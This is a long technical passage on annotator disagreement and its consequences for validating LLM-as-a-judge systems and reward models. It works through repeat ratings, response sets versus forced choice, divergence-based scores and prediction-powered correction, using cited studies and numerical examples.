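Careful raters can also be inconsistent if the items or the question are unclear. Imagine a panel C whose members always agree on 60% of items and find the other 40% so unclear that they answer at random each time. Alpha is again 0.60 and repeat agreement is 80%, as in panel A, but the fault lies in the items or the question. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) describes an expert who divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven labels, such as "exchange" or "negotiation". The expert repeated this at intervals of five weeks to ten months. The segment boundaries stayed fairly stable, with kappas of 0.47 to 0.73, but the kappas for the labels were only 0.17 to 0.29. The expert had invented the labels, so unfamiliarity with them cannot explain the low agreement, but it may have arisen because the labels had names and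 no definitions. These results come from only one reader.

Consistency doesn't prove that a rater has a considered view either. Someone who misread the instructions may misapply them in the same way two weeks later. Raters may also remember their answers if the interval between rounds is short, and may have learned something or changed their minds if it is long. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), annotators rated how subjective 250 texts were, and their initial scores correlated with one another at less than 0.25. When two annotators scored the texts again, their new scores correlated with each other at 0.68, more than either person's new scores did with their own old ones. Random error cannot explain this, because stable habits should make people agree with themselves at least as well as with others. Both annotators' approach to the task must have changed between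 the rounds.

Abercrombie and colleagues proposed that stable raters who disagree indicate a subjective item, and unstable raters who disagree indicate an ambiguous item, a difficult one or poor work. To check this, two researchers labelled the items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. Their labels did not predict the agreement patterns, but the two researchers also agreed poorly with each other, with kappas from 0.02 to 0.47 across the tasks, so the check could hardly have succeeded even if the proposal were right. Panel B suggests a further problem with the proposal. An ambiguous question can make each rater waver, but it can also lead each rater to stick to one reading.

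### Removing inconsistency from the label counts

Repeat ratings can also correct the label counts themselves. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, want to know each person's "primary label", the one that person would give most often if asked many times. If a rater departs from the primary label with probability f, two ratings by that rater differ with probability 2f(1 − f). Solving for f from the observed rate of self-disagreement, s, gives

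f = (1 − √(1 − 2s)) / 2

A self-disagreement rate of 20% gives 11.3%, the error rate in panel A. For a yes/no question, if a share p of the ratings say yes, the estimated share of people whose primary label is yes is

p* = (p − f) / (1 − 2f)

with values below 0 or above 1 moved to the nearest limit. An item in panel A that splits 89–11 becomes unanimous. In panel B, f is zero and the splits stay as they are. Gordon and colleagues usually estimate f for groups of items with similar splits, because few datasets have many repeats of any one item.

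They applied the method to five datasets. The largest contains 1.8 million online comments that people labelled as toxic or not, with about 100,000 repeat ratings. When most raters called a comment toxic, 71% of the individual ratings agreed before the correction and 77% after it. Even with the correction, about half of all primary "toxic" labels were on comments that the majority considered acceptable, so a classifier that always predicted the majority label would miss all of those labels.

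Correcting for inconsistency made little difference to ratings of adult content. The majority label matched 79.1% of individual ratings before the correction and 79.5% after it, so almost all of the disagreement appeared stable. For the credibility of climate articles, the match rose from 49.1% to 62.6%. The corrected figure is less certain, because Gordon and colleagues had no repeat ratings for that dataset and estimated f from similarities between raters. When they tried both methods on the adult-content data, the similarity method gave an f of 0.226 and the repeat ratings gave 0.054.

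They also tested the correction on 577 comments that some people had rated at least three times, using each person's most common answer as the primary label. The correction closed only 27% of the accuracy gap between ordinary ratings and primary labels.

The formula also fails on panel C. It leaves a 50–50 split unchanged for every f below one-half, so a developer who estimated f from the whole dataset would mistake people who were guessing for two groups with firm opinions. Some repeat ratings also come from attention checks, in which people may recognise the item. If they do, they will seem more consistent than they are, and the correction will remove too little of the disagreement.

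### More raters and the shape of the splits

With 100 raters, panel A would split about 89–11 on every item. Panels B and C would be unanimous on 60% of items and split about evenly on the rest. These patterns are much harder to tell apart with five raters, because 10% of panel A's items would split 3–2 by chance, and five raters have a one in 16 chance of agreeing unanimously on an item that divides the population evenly.

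Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested whether disagreements recur with new raters. They took 500 sentence pairs from five datasets and asked 50 people per pair to mark on a slider how likely the second sentence was to be true, given the first. They removed 14 people whose ratings correlated unusually poorly with other people's. They also rescaled each person's ratings to the same average and spread, which removes much of the difference in how people use a slider. After further cleaning, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

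They then held out ten ratings of each pair and fitted two models to the rest: a single bell curve, which represented one true answer plus noise, and a mixture of curves, which allowed for several answers. One curve was enough for most pairs. But on 20% of pairs, the mixture had a second curve with more than a fifth of the weight, and where the two fits differed, the mixture usually predicted the held-out ratings better. On one of these pairs, people apparently disagreed about whether swatting something means hitting it with force.

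Two bell curves can fit a question's ratings better than one even when all the raters read the question the same way, because ratings that pile up at one end of a slider have a lopsided distribution. Recurring peaks also don't show whether individual raters are consistent, since panel C would produce them too.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski also tested whether people disagreed because they lacked context. In a separate experiment, they showed raters a pair of words, a pair of sentences containing those words, or a whole paragraph followed by a sentence. The variance of the ratings rose with more context, from 0.34 to 0.41 to 0.56. Longer texts are harder to read carefully, which could explain this. However, the mixture's advantage over a single curve also grew, from 0.11 for words to 0.21 for sentences, and inattention should not create extra peaks. The added context was just the surrounding Wikipedia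 text, so supplying a specific missing fact, such as whether the user who wants an essay is a pupil, might still reduce disagreement.

A developer who collects many ratings to study disagreement cannot use agreement to check the quality of those ratings. Nie and colleagues instead used check items with near-unanimous labels. Workers had to get five of these right before they could start and then score at least 75% on a short training set. Later, about one item in ten was a hidden check. On sentence pairs, 40% of workers failed the entry test, and the researchers blocked another 14% for low scores afterwards. The remaining workers got about 8% of the checks wrong. Slips at that rate would produce splits of about 92–8, so they cannot explain an item that divides 100 people evenly. But workers who pass easy checks may still misread hard items, and the checks do not measure how often.

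### Written reasons

Asking raters to explain their labels can reveal causes of disagreement that label counts would not. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, had four people label 500 of the MNLI items that Nie and colleagues had used. The raters could choose several labels per item and justified each choice in one sentence, producing 1,933 explanations. At least a month later, each rater read all the explanations for an item, including their own, with names removed, and judged whether each explanation made sense for its label.

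Annotators rejected 11% of their own explanations. Agreement (alpha) was 0.35 for the original labels, 0.50 after the researchers dropped the explanations that their own writers rejected, and 0.69 when they kept only those that at least two of the other three annotators accepted. Some of this increase is automatic, particularly in the last step, because a label that others reject is usually one that they did not give. Items still had an average of 1.50 different labels after annotators corrected their own work, down from 1.76.

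The paper reports errors on 188 of the 500 items (37.6%). This appears to count every item on which a rater rejected one of their own explanations. Under the paper's stricter definition, a label is an error only if none of the raters who gave it still accepts an explanation for it. By that definition, 129 labels are errors, affecting at most 26% of items.

Even this definition can be disputed. One item pairs a statement that preprints for newspapers might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each with a claim that they can cost as much as $5. One rater labeled this a contradiction and later rejected their own explanation for the label, but two of the other three people accepted it. Whether the label is an error or a defensible reading depends on whose judgment counts, the rater's or the others'. Reading other people's reasons may help a rater notice a slip, but it may also lead someone to abandon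 a sound minority view. A rater who writes well could also invent a good reason for a label they chose carelessly.

In LiveNLI, a related dataset, people also explain their choices. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) reports that people chose a single label in 83% of responses, though they could have chosen more than one, and concludes that most of the variation is between people who are each fairly sure. That conclusion needs support from repeat ratings. In the similar task that Abercrombie and colleagues used, people changed their answers on 27% of items, so someone who picks one label today may pick another in two weeks.

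Explanations can also reveal disagreement on items where the labels agree. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) found people giving the same label for different reasons in about 13% of cases. Two raters might both give a reply a 4, one because it is accurate and the other because it is kind. They would disagree on a reply that is accurate but unkind. But sorting explanations into causes is difficult. When the researchers relabeled items that others had already sorted using an existing list of causes, alpha between the two sets of labels was only 0.30, even though both used the same list.

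### Variance components

If several people each rate the same items more than once, a developer can divide the variance of the ratings into four parts: differences between items, differences in raters' overall severity, the interaction between item and rater, and a residual. The interaction measures how much raters' scores for particular items consistently differ from what their overall severity would predict.

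| Share of variance | Panel A | Panel B | Panel C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Rater severity | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Item–rater interaction | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| Residual | 40% | 0% | 40% |

If each person rates each item only once, the last two rows can't be separated and the panels look identical. Panels A and C look the same even with repeat ratings, so the developer also needs to know how the raters split.

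The components also show what to collect next. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three annotators rated emojis that language models had produced for 290 sentences. Differences between annotators accounted for 29.1% of the random variance, the interaction for 22.9%, the residual for 32.6% and sentences for 7.3%. Differences between the models, which the benchmark was supposed to evaluate, accounted for only 0.7% of the total variation. Leaving out one annotator changed the winning model in two of three cases. The researchers estimate that a reliability of 0.80 would require 27 annotators, and that with three annotators no number of extra sentences would be enough. A large annotator component could mean that some annotators are more severe or that they have different tastes in emojis, and the percentages alone don't show which.

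Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, applied this approach to the VariErr judgments. They estimated how much the chance of accepting an explanation varied with four factors, and found variances of 0.94 for the item, 1.16 for the judge, 0.02 for the explanation's author and 0.23 for the pairing of judge and author. They concluded that a model with several coherent readings fits the data better than one with a single truth.

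The evidence is weaker than that. By their own criterion, several truths would make the author and pairing variances much larger than the item variance, but together they come to only 0.25, against 0.94 for the item variance. The largest component reflects some judges accepting more explanations than others, which could be leniency. There were only four people, and the 16 pairings include each person judging their own explanations, so there would be pairing variance if people favoured their own work. Chew and colleagues caution that two people may agree consistently because they share a shortcut, had the same training or are both experts, so pairing effects do not prove that several readings are valid.

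### Rater subgroups

If the raters fall into two camps, the same people should keep siding together, which a developer can check without knowing anything about them. In panel B, a group of five with three people from one camp and two from the other would split 3–2 on every item the camps disagree on, with the same three always on one side. In panel C, the sides would change from item to item.

Comparing known groups, such as pharmacists and lay people, is more common but can miss much of the disagreement. Suppose 75% of pharmacists and 25% of lay people belong to one of panel B's camps. The two groups' majority labels would differ on every item where the camps conflict. Yet two pharmacists would still disagree on 37.5% of those items. Two people drawn from an equal mix of both groups would disagree on 50%, so profession would explain only a quarter of the disagreement.

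*Who and What?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from real annotations: individual reactions to particular items seemed to matter more than annotators' characteristics or the items alone. Developers who compare many groups will also find some differences by chance, and a real difference may reflect skill rather than perspective. *NUTMEG* (2025) tries to separate skill from perspective with a statistical model that estimates each annotator's competence along with the differences between groups. The model recovered each group's correct labels in synthetic data, but no such model can distinguish a mistake that a whole group makes from a shared perspective.

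### Rewriting the guideline

If people disagree because a term is vague, defining it should reduce the disagreement. A guideline specifying one reading would raise alpha in panel B from 0.60 to 1 if everyone followed it, but would not raise it in panel A. The same test could show whether raters in panel C guess because the question is unclear or because they don't know the right drug dose, since the guideline would improve their ratings only in the first case.

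A test of reworded guidelines should change only the wording. HelpSteer2 clarified its guidelines but also removed raters and discarded ratings, so its results don't show how much the clarification contributed. Agreement can also rise when the same people return to the task, as it did with the Estonian annotators. The developer should therefore assign new raters at random to the old or the new wording. A stronger design uses two new guidelines, one for each suspected reading. If the ambiguity is real, agreement should rise within both groups, and the two groups should label the same contested items differently.

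When rewriting a question doesn't improve agreement, the result is harder to interpret than when it does. Gordon and colleagues cite a study in which providing a definition of hate speech did little to improve agreement. The annotators may have had different values, or the definition may have been as vague as the term.

Higher agreement is not always an improvement. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), a study of video labelling, points out that agreement can rise because arbitrary variation has fallen or because meaningful differences have been lost. If a guideline told raters to score replies by length, they would agree closely, but their scores would be a poor measure of helpfulness. Raters who follow a definition may also still think it is the wrong one, so rewriting the guideline can hide a disagreement about values without resolving it.

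### Treating disagreement as signal

Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, argues that researchers should stop treating disagreement as noise by default. Many questions about language have more than one plausible answer, and a majority label discards that information. The dataset then has one answer per item, the model learns to give that answer, and the evaluation penalises any other. Plank prefers the word "variation" because "disagreement" suggests that only one side can be right, and asks researchers to publish every annotator's labels. Panel B supports this argument, since a majority label hides the conflict on 40% of the items, which a published 3–2 split would show. How to validate a judge on such items is a separate problem.

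Plank's definition of variation assumes that people gave their best judgment and excludes slips of attention, and Plank calls separating error from signal an open challenge. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) observes that research on variation rarely addresses annotation quality. Researchers can therefore easily attribute a low alpha to diverse perspectives without checking for error. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025), for example, acknowledges that it does not separate error from legitimate differences, but says that low to moderate agreement among experts who had designed the rating scheme clearly indicates subjectivity. Such agreement might indicate subjectivity, but it might also mean that the scheme is vague or that the experts were inconsistent, as Shvets's expert was.

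Strict filtering has its own drawbacks. *Balancing Quality and Variation* reports that methods for removing spammers distort the distribution of labels, and notes that genuine annotators can fail attention checks for innocent reasons.

A reasonable rule is to treat an unusual rating as a perspective only if some evidence supports that reading, such as the rater giving the same answer again or other people accepting the rater's reason. Even strong evidence of this kind does not make the rating correct. A lay rater who gives 5 out of 5 to the reply with the wrong drug dose might well repeat the score two weeks later and give an explanation that other lay raters accept.

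## Validating a judge when more than one rating is defensible

Even after a developer removes careless raters and clarifies the guideline, a panel may still split over some replies because more than one rating is reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. The usual validation method doesn't account for it, since each rater must pick one label, the developer takes the majority, and a judge that gives any other label counts as wrong. The paper's first version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, gives two examples. Raters can reasonably differ over whether a long reply is helpful, and whether a remark is toxic may depend on the culture of the people reading it.

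### Forced choice and response sets

Most rating tasks use forced choice, in which a rater picks one option even if two seem right. The alternative is to ask for a response set, which contains every option the rater considers reasonable. A yes/no question has three possible response sets (yes, no, and both), but forced choice allows only two answers.

Guerdan and colleagues model this in three steps. The first is the distribution of stable views, θ, which contains the response sets that people would give if they rated carefully. Next, an error matrix E gives the probability that someone slips and reports a different set. Finally, a matrix F gives the probability that someone with a given set picks each option when allowed only one. The distribution of forced-choice answers is then

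O = F E θ

Suppose raters must decide whether the comment "Brilliant plan, genius" is toxic. If they rated carefully and could mark both answers, 30% would mark only "toxic", 30% only "not toxic", and 40% both, because the comment could be an insult or a joke between friends. If everyone in that 40% picks "not toxic" when forced to choose, the split is 30% "toxic" to 70% "not toxic". If a tenth of the raters who would mark only "toxic" also miss the sarcasm and answer "not toxic", the split becomes 27% to 73%.

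A developer can't tell from the final split alone how many raters find each label reasonable. If 30% choose "toxic" and 70% choose "not toxic", anywhere from 30% to 100% could find "toxic" reasonable, even if nobody makes a mistake. Repeat ratings would expose mistakes but not the effect of forced choice, since a rater who always chooses "not toxic" when both labels seem reasonable is consistent. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced-choice answers reveal the response sets (the labels each rater finds reasonable) only if every possible set has its own option. For a yes/no question, the developer could add "maybe" and tell raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable.

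### How the usual score can pick the wrong judge

Now suppose the developer runs two judges many times on this comment, in both formats.

| | Only "toxic" | Only "not toxic" | Both | Picks "toxic" when forced | Accepts "toxic" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30% | 30% | 40% | 30% | 70% |
| Judge A | 30% | 30% | 40% | 70% | 70% |
| Judge B | 30% | 70% | 0% | 30% | 30% |

Judge A's response sets match the human ones exactly, but when both labels fit and it must choose one, it always picks "toxic". Its most common forced answer is therefore "toxic", which counts as wrong because most people chose "not toxic". Judge B counts as right because its most common forced answer is "not toxic".

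Suppose the developer works for a platform that hides any comment that at least half of people would accept as toxic. Under that policy the platform should hide this comment, which judge A would do and judge B would not, so the usual score ranks the wrong judge higher. But if the platform hid only comments that most people call toxic when forced to choose, judge B would be the right one.

Guerdan and colleagues recommend scoring judges by the squared difference between the shares of people and of judge runs that accept each label. People accept "toxic" 70% of the time and "not toxic" 70% of the time. Judge A has the same shares and an error of zero. Judge B accepts "toxic" only 30% of the time, for an error of 0.40², or 0.16. (Their own two-option example shows a similar reversal but understates it. They give one judge's acceptance of the second option as 0.60, while its response sets add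 up to 1.00, which makes its error 0.17 instead of 0.01.)

Forced choice does little harm if judges and people lean the same way when undecided. In simulations with 50 artificial judges, Guerdan and colleagues found that choosing judges by the usual scores worked about as well as using the response-set score when both leaned the same way, or when every response set had its own option. The usual scores worked much worse when people and judges leaned in opposite directions.

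### Evidence from 11 rating tasks

The final version of the paper tests nine commercial models on 11 real rating tasks. Judges selected by standard forced-choice validation performed up to 31% worse than judges selected with response sets. The first version, which used five models and one toxicity dataset, reported 34%. Performance means how well a judge reproduces the decisions about which outputs to block, and the estimated share of outputs with a property such as toxicity, that a developer would get from people's response sets.

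The human response sets in this experiment were partly hypothetical. The researchers could give the models both formats, but the existing datasets contained only forced-choice answers from people, so they assumed different values for β, the probability that someone who chose the negative label would also have accepted the positive one. In the toxicity example, β is 0.40/0.70, or 0.57. They took the range of values from the models, whose estimates for the fluency of summaries ran from about 0.10 to 0.53. The 31% shows how badly the usual validation could do if people behave as assumed, not how badly it does in practice. The comparison also favours the response-set score because it defines good performance by response sets.

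In LiveNLI, people judged whether one text follows from another and could choose several labels, but 83% of responses contained only one, so β is probably below 0.2 for most labels. In an intermediate version of the experiment, the best forced-choice score did nearly as well as the response-set score until β reached 0.2 or 0.3. Raters might accept both labels more often for toxicity or helpfulness, but forced-choice data can't show whether they do.

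Even when people accept only the label they chose, the models' own tendencies can lead a developer to select a worse judge. Guerdan and colleagues modeled this case for the fluency of summaries by setting β to zero for people. One forced-choice score still selected GPT-3.5 Turbo over Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and that choice added 0.28 to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries.

A developer who already has forced-choice ratings can keep them and ask the raters to mark every reasonable score on a small sample. In the experiment, 100 ratings in both formats were enough to estimate how undecided raters choose, and a score based on that estimate did almost as well as one that used the assumed value. In the running example, the sample could be 20 of the replies, each marked by all five raters.

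Response sets have their own weakness, because "reasonable" is as open to interpretation as "helpful". One rater may mark every score that somebody might defend, while another marks only the scores they are torn between. Response sets also make it easy to be too lenient with a judge. If a developer counted the judge's label as correct whenever most raters accept it, every label would be correct for the comment about the genius, because 70% of raters accept each one.

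### Comparing distributions instead of labels

Without response sets, a developer can still avoid reducing the panel to one label by comparing the whole distribution of human ratings with the distribution of the judge's ratings over many runs. A common measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For human shares P and judge shares Q, it is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P log(P/Q)

It is zero if the distributions match and infinite if people used a label that never appeared in the judge's runs. That can happen by accident. A judge that gives a label 10% of the time will fail to produce it in ten runs about 35% of the time. The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids this by comparing each distribution with their average, M:

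JSD = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

With logarithms to base 2, it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no label in common.

Jensen–Shannon divergence rewards different behaviour from a test based on the average. When two raters give a reply a 1 and three give it a 5, the alternative annotator test favours a judge that gives the mean, 3.4. The divergence is zero for a judge that gives a 1 in 40% of runs and a 5 in the other 60%, but it is the worst possible for a judge that always gives a 3, because no rater gave a 3. The divergence also ignores the order of the scale. If every rater gives a 5, a judge that always gives a 4 scores as badly as one that always gives a 1.

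Comparing distributions also requires many ratings per item. Suppose a comment divides the population evenly and a judge gives each label half the time, which is a perfect match. Five raters can't split evenly, so the judge's expected divergence from their ratings is 0.047, compared with about 0.002 for 100 raters. A judge whose real split was 60–40 would diverge from the population by only 0.007, so on any one comment the noise from a panel of five would hide an error of ten percentage points.

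More items can partly make up for having few raters. With squared error or KL(P‖Q), a small panel's noise adds the same amount, on average, to every judge's score, so it doesn't bias the ranking of judges over many items. Jensen–Shannon divergence lacks this property. But in simulations with 100 items, Guerdan and colleagues found that one to three ratings per item led to poor choices of judge whichever score they used. Among the forced-choice scores they tried on real data, KL(P‖Q) generally selected the best judges, and KL(Q‖P), which swaps the people and the judge, did worse.

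Elangovan and colleagues proposed binned Jensen–Shannon divergence, which pools ratings across items. The developer sorts the items into bins by the panel's majority or median label, then compares all the human ratings in each bin with the judge's ratings in the same bin. The developer then averages the results across bins, giving larger bins more weight. Five ratings per item may be enough with this method, because a bin of 100 items contains 500 human ratings.

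Pooling discards information about which items people disagreed on. Suppose five raters label each comment, and in the "toxic" bin, all five call half the comments "toxic" while only three of the five call the other half "toxic". The combined ratings are 80% "toxic". A judge that wrongly labels 40% of the unanimous comments "not toxic" and calls all the divided ones "toxic" also reaches 80%, so its divergence is zero.

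Binning also brings back the selection effect, since the same ratings define the bins and serve as the target. Among comments that half the population would rate "toxic", those that happen to get a "toxic" majority from five raters have 69% "toxic" ratings on average. A new rater from the same population would rate these comments "toxic" half the time and so appear too lenient.

No distribution-based score fixes the problem with forced choice. Judge B reproduces the human 30–70 split exactly, so its divergence is zero, while judge A's is 0.12. It is also doubtful whether a judge's variation from run to run should be expected to resemble disagreement among people. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu and Revel, 2025) found that models can give nuanced assessments of topics without a human consensus in open-ended answers, but tend to take a side when they act as judges. A judge that always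 takes the same side on an evenly divided item has a divergence of 0.31, whichever side it takes.

### When a reliable panel is the wrong target

All of these scores assume that the panel's opinions are the right target. SummEval's two panels show that this assumption is risky even when a panel's average ratings are reliable. Narayanan's largest judge correlated with the three experts at 0.43 to 0.61, depending on which quality was rated, but with the five crowdworkers at only 0.03 to 0.07. Each panel's average coherence rating was still reliable (0.79 for the experts and 0.83 for the crowdworkers).

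A better judge would not have closed the gap between the correlation with the experts and the correlation with the crowdworkers. Narayanan tested six Qwen models ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 for the smallest model to 0.55 for the largest, though not at every step, while the correlation with the crowdworkers stayed between 0.02 and 0.05.

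A developer can expose the problem by checking where the variance in the ratings comes from. SummEval has summaries of 100 articles by 16 systems. Narayanan calculated η², the share of the variance in the scores that is explained by which system wrote the summary:

η² = (variation between the systems' average scores) / (total variation)

The same calculation works for articles. These are the results for coherence:

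| | η² by system | η² by article |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' average | 0.300 | 0.144 |
| Crowdworkers' average | 0.006 | 0.128 |
| Largest judge | 0.381 | 0.161 |
| Expected by chance | 0.009 | 0.062 |

The crowdworkers' ratings separated the systems no better than random numbers would. The results for the other three qualities were much the same. A developer could have learned from this table, before testing any judge, that the crowd panel was no use for finding which system wrote the best summaries.

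A high η² is not evidence of validity, however. The system that wrote a summary explains 34% of the variance in the summary's log length, compared with an average of 27% of the variance in the experts' ratings, so a scorer that only counted words would pass the check. The largest judge's scores do track length, but removing the effect of length lowered its average η² only from 0.395 to 0.369. The check is also irrelevant to a developer who wants to filter a single chatbot's replies, because there are no systems to compare.

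### What the crowdworkers agreed on

Most of what the crowdworkers agreed on was specific to individual summaries, yet had almost nothing to do with the system that wrote the summary, its length or the experts' opinion of it. About 83% of the variance in their average coherence rating was reliable, but system and article together account for only 13% of it, and chance alone would give about 7%. Narayanan concludes that the crowdworkers responded to properties that all summaries of an article share, but such properties explain only a small part of their agreement.

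The crowdworkers' habit of giving a summary similar scores on all four qualities does not explain this. If they had simply been rating overall quality, their overall scores should have followed the experts', but Narayanan found a correlation of only 0.07 between the two.

A more mundane explanation would be that the crowd's ratings were attached to the wrong summaries of the right articles. Such a mix-up would preserve the agreement among crowdworkers and the differences between articles, but would erase the differences between systems. It would also fit the pattern of agreement between the two panels, which is lowest on factual consistency (0.006), the one quality on which the experts' scores did not vary by article, and highest on relevance (0.072), on which those scores varied most by article. This is conjecture, and a shared influence such as the order in which people saw the summaries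 might produce a similar pattern. Narayanan checked that the data reproduce the published alphas, but that check would not have caught a mix-up, because alpha stays the same when whole sets of ratings move from one summary to another.

Alpha also cannot show which panel was right. In the first round, the experts' alpha was 0.41, below the crowdworkers' 0.49. It rose to 0.71 in the second round, after the experts had seen one another's scores. A developer who chose the panel with the higher alpha would have picked the crowdworkers after the first round and the experts after the second.

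One dataset cannot show how often this happens. Narayanan examined 13 resources for validating judges and found only SummEval suitable for the full test, which needs individual ratings from two identifiable panels on the same items, covering several systems. Many datasets combine their raters' scores into one, which makes such a conflict undetectable. The test also used only one family of judges and one prompt template, whose criteria differed from the human raters' instructions.

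### Other evaluations with conflicting panels

In an earlier case from machine translation, Freitag and colleagues had professional translators mark the errors in translations from an annual competition and weight them by severity (*Experts, Errors, and Context*, 2021). The competition had relied on crowdworkers' overall scores. Narayanan recounts that the two methods ranked the systems substantially differently, and that some automatic metrics followed the professionals' ratings more closely than the crowdworkers did. A developer who had validated those metrics against the crowdworkers' scores would have underrated them.

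Panels can conflict even when researchers try to repeat the same evaluation exactly. *Using LLM Judgements for Sanity Checking Results and Reproducibility of Human Evaluations* (Huidrom and Belz, 2025) examines three published human evaluations, each repeated by two other teams under closely matched conditions. In every case, one repeat agreed with the original and the other contradicted it.

One of the evaluations ranked three systems by how well their explanations of fact-checks covered the important points. The average ranks from a group of three large language models correlated at 0.95 with the original results, 0.97 with one repeat and −0.25 with the other. With only three systems, even a correlation of 0.95 could easily arise by chance. The evidence is stronger for a study of meeting summaries, in which all nine groups of models agreed closely with the original and one repeat, but not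 at all with the other repeat.

Huidrom and Belz suggest using models to decide which repeat to trust, because one human evaluation is more likely to be wrong than all the others and the models together. This argument relies on the models' errors being independent, but the groups shared many models, and models may share a bias with one panel of people. The models' agreement is a good reason to look for a mistake in the odd repeat, such as a reversed scale or a changed instruction, but a weak reason to discard that repeat if no mistake is found.

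### Correcting a judge's scores with human labels

Developers often want a judge to estimate an overall rate, such as the share of a chatbot's replies that are helpful, and can accept mistakes on single replies if they know how to correct the rate. Suppose a judge passes 90% of helpful replies and 30% of the others. If half of one chatbot's replies are helpful, the judge passes 60% of its replies, which is ten points too high. If 90% of another chatbot's replies are helpful, the judge passes 84%, which is six points too low. The judge's errors therefore also shrink the difference between the chatbots, from 40 points to 24.

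Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a small set of human labels to correct the judge's average score. In its basic form, the developer takes the judge's average over all replies and adds the human average minus the judge's average on the labelled ones. If the judge passes 60% of all replies and 60% of the 200 labelled ones, and people pass 50% of the labelled ones, the corrected figure is 60 + (50 − 60), or 50%.

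Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, estimate the judge's two error rates instead. Let p be the share of replies the judge passes, q₁ its accuracy on helpful replies and q₀ its accuracy on unhelpful ones. The corrected share is

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Here that is (0.60 + 0.70 − 1)/(0.70 + 0.90 − 1), or 50%.

The two methods give different estimates if the labelled replies are not typical of the full set. The table shows the expected estimates when 50% of the labelled replies are helpful, as in the full set, and when 80% are.

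| Method | 50% of labelled replies helpful | 80% of labelled replies helpful | Standard error (50% case) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 60% | 60% | 0.5 points |
| 200 human labels alone | 50% | 80% | 3.5 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 50% | 62% | 3.1 points |
| Lee and colleagues | 50% | 50% | 4.6 points |

Lee and colleagues' method works on the unusual sample because it requires only that the judge's error rates be the same in both sets. That assumption can fail too. If a new chatbot makes subtler mistakes than those in the labelled set, q₀ will be lower for its replies. When a feature like length affects the judge, Lee and colleagues suggest estimating the error rates separately for groups of replies, such as short and long ones.

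The corrected estimate is robust but less precise, because dividing by q₀ + q₁ − 1 magnifies the uncertainty in the numerator. In this example, the developer would get a more precise answer from the 200 human labels alone, provided they came from a random sample. Lee and colleagues found the same for real judges on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two chatbots' answers. No judge they tested was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to have a lower variance than human labels alone, though stronger judges came closer.

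### When the human label is not the truth

Both corrections treat the human labels as correct. If they aren't, the developer replaces the judge's errors with the panel's.

Even random slips cause bias when the labels are yes or no. Suppose 20% of replies are helpful and people mislabel 10% of replies of either kind. They will call 26% helpful, because there are more unhelpful replies to mislabel. Now take a judge that never makes a mistake and passes exactly 20%. With a random sample of labels, both methods will "correct" its 20% to 26%. More labels only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong figure. (Averages of graded scores are safer, because errors that average zero cancel out.)

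Noisy labels also make the correction for an unusual sample less reliable. If half of the labelled replies are helpful, the same slips make the perfect judge appear 90% accurate on both kinds of reply. The formula then gives (0.20 + 0.90 − 1)/0.80, or 12.5%, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected 20%. Using the majority vote of several raters reduces this error if their slips are independent.

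The correction does not help with mistakes that the raters share. If lay raters approve of friendly replies that give the wrong drug dose, the corrected total will count those replies as helpful, even if the judge caught the error. If a developer used a panel like SummEval's crowdworkers to correct each system's average separately, the correction would remove nearly all the differences between the systems, including those on which the judge and the experts agreed.

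Guerdan and colleagues point out that prediction-powered inference also inherits the problem with forced choice. For a set of comments that all divide people in the same way as "Brilliant plan, genius", the corrected share of toxic comments will be 30% if the developer has one forced-choice label per comment, and 0% with the majority vote of a very large panel. It will be 100% if a comment counts as toxic whenever most people accept that label. The raters' views are the same in all three cases, so the developer cannot determine which figure to report by collecting more labels.

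## What disagreement shows about underspecified alignment targets

Unclear labels make it hard to interpret a developer's report of how many of a chatbot's comments are toxic. If the developer also trains the chatbot on those labels, they change what it writes.

### From ratings to a reward

In the usual training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people see two replies to the same request and choose the better one. The developer trains a reward model on these choices to give preferred replies higher scores, then trains the chatbot to write replies that score highly. Other language models may later judge whether the chatbot is "helpful", "harmless" or "honest".

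Developers have often let raters decide what words like "helpful" and "harmful" mean. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation that it largely let crowdworkers use their own intuitions about helpfulness and harmfulness for an early dataset. OpenAI chose its labellers partly by how well they agreed with its researchers.

Many reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry formula, which converts the difference between two replies' rewards into the probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B:

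P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose a user asks for a school essay. Reply A is a finished essay, reply B is an outline with advice, and 60% of the raters' choices favour A. The best-fitting reward difference is ln(0.60/0.40), or 0.41. It is the same whether every rater would choose the essay six times out of ten, or 60% of raters would always choose the essay and 40% would always choose the outline. As with the two panels that had the same alpha, the developer would need repeat ratings to tell these cases apart.

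How the chatbot should behave may depend on which case it is. In both cases, if it always writes the essay, 60% of its replies will be the ones users would have chosen. But if users are firmly divided, the chatbot could satisfy nearly all of them by asking which they want. Asking would help much less if they were all close to indifferent.

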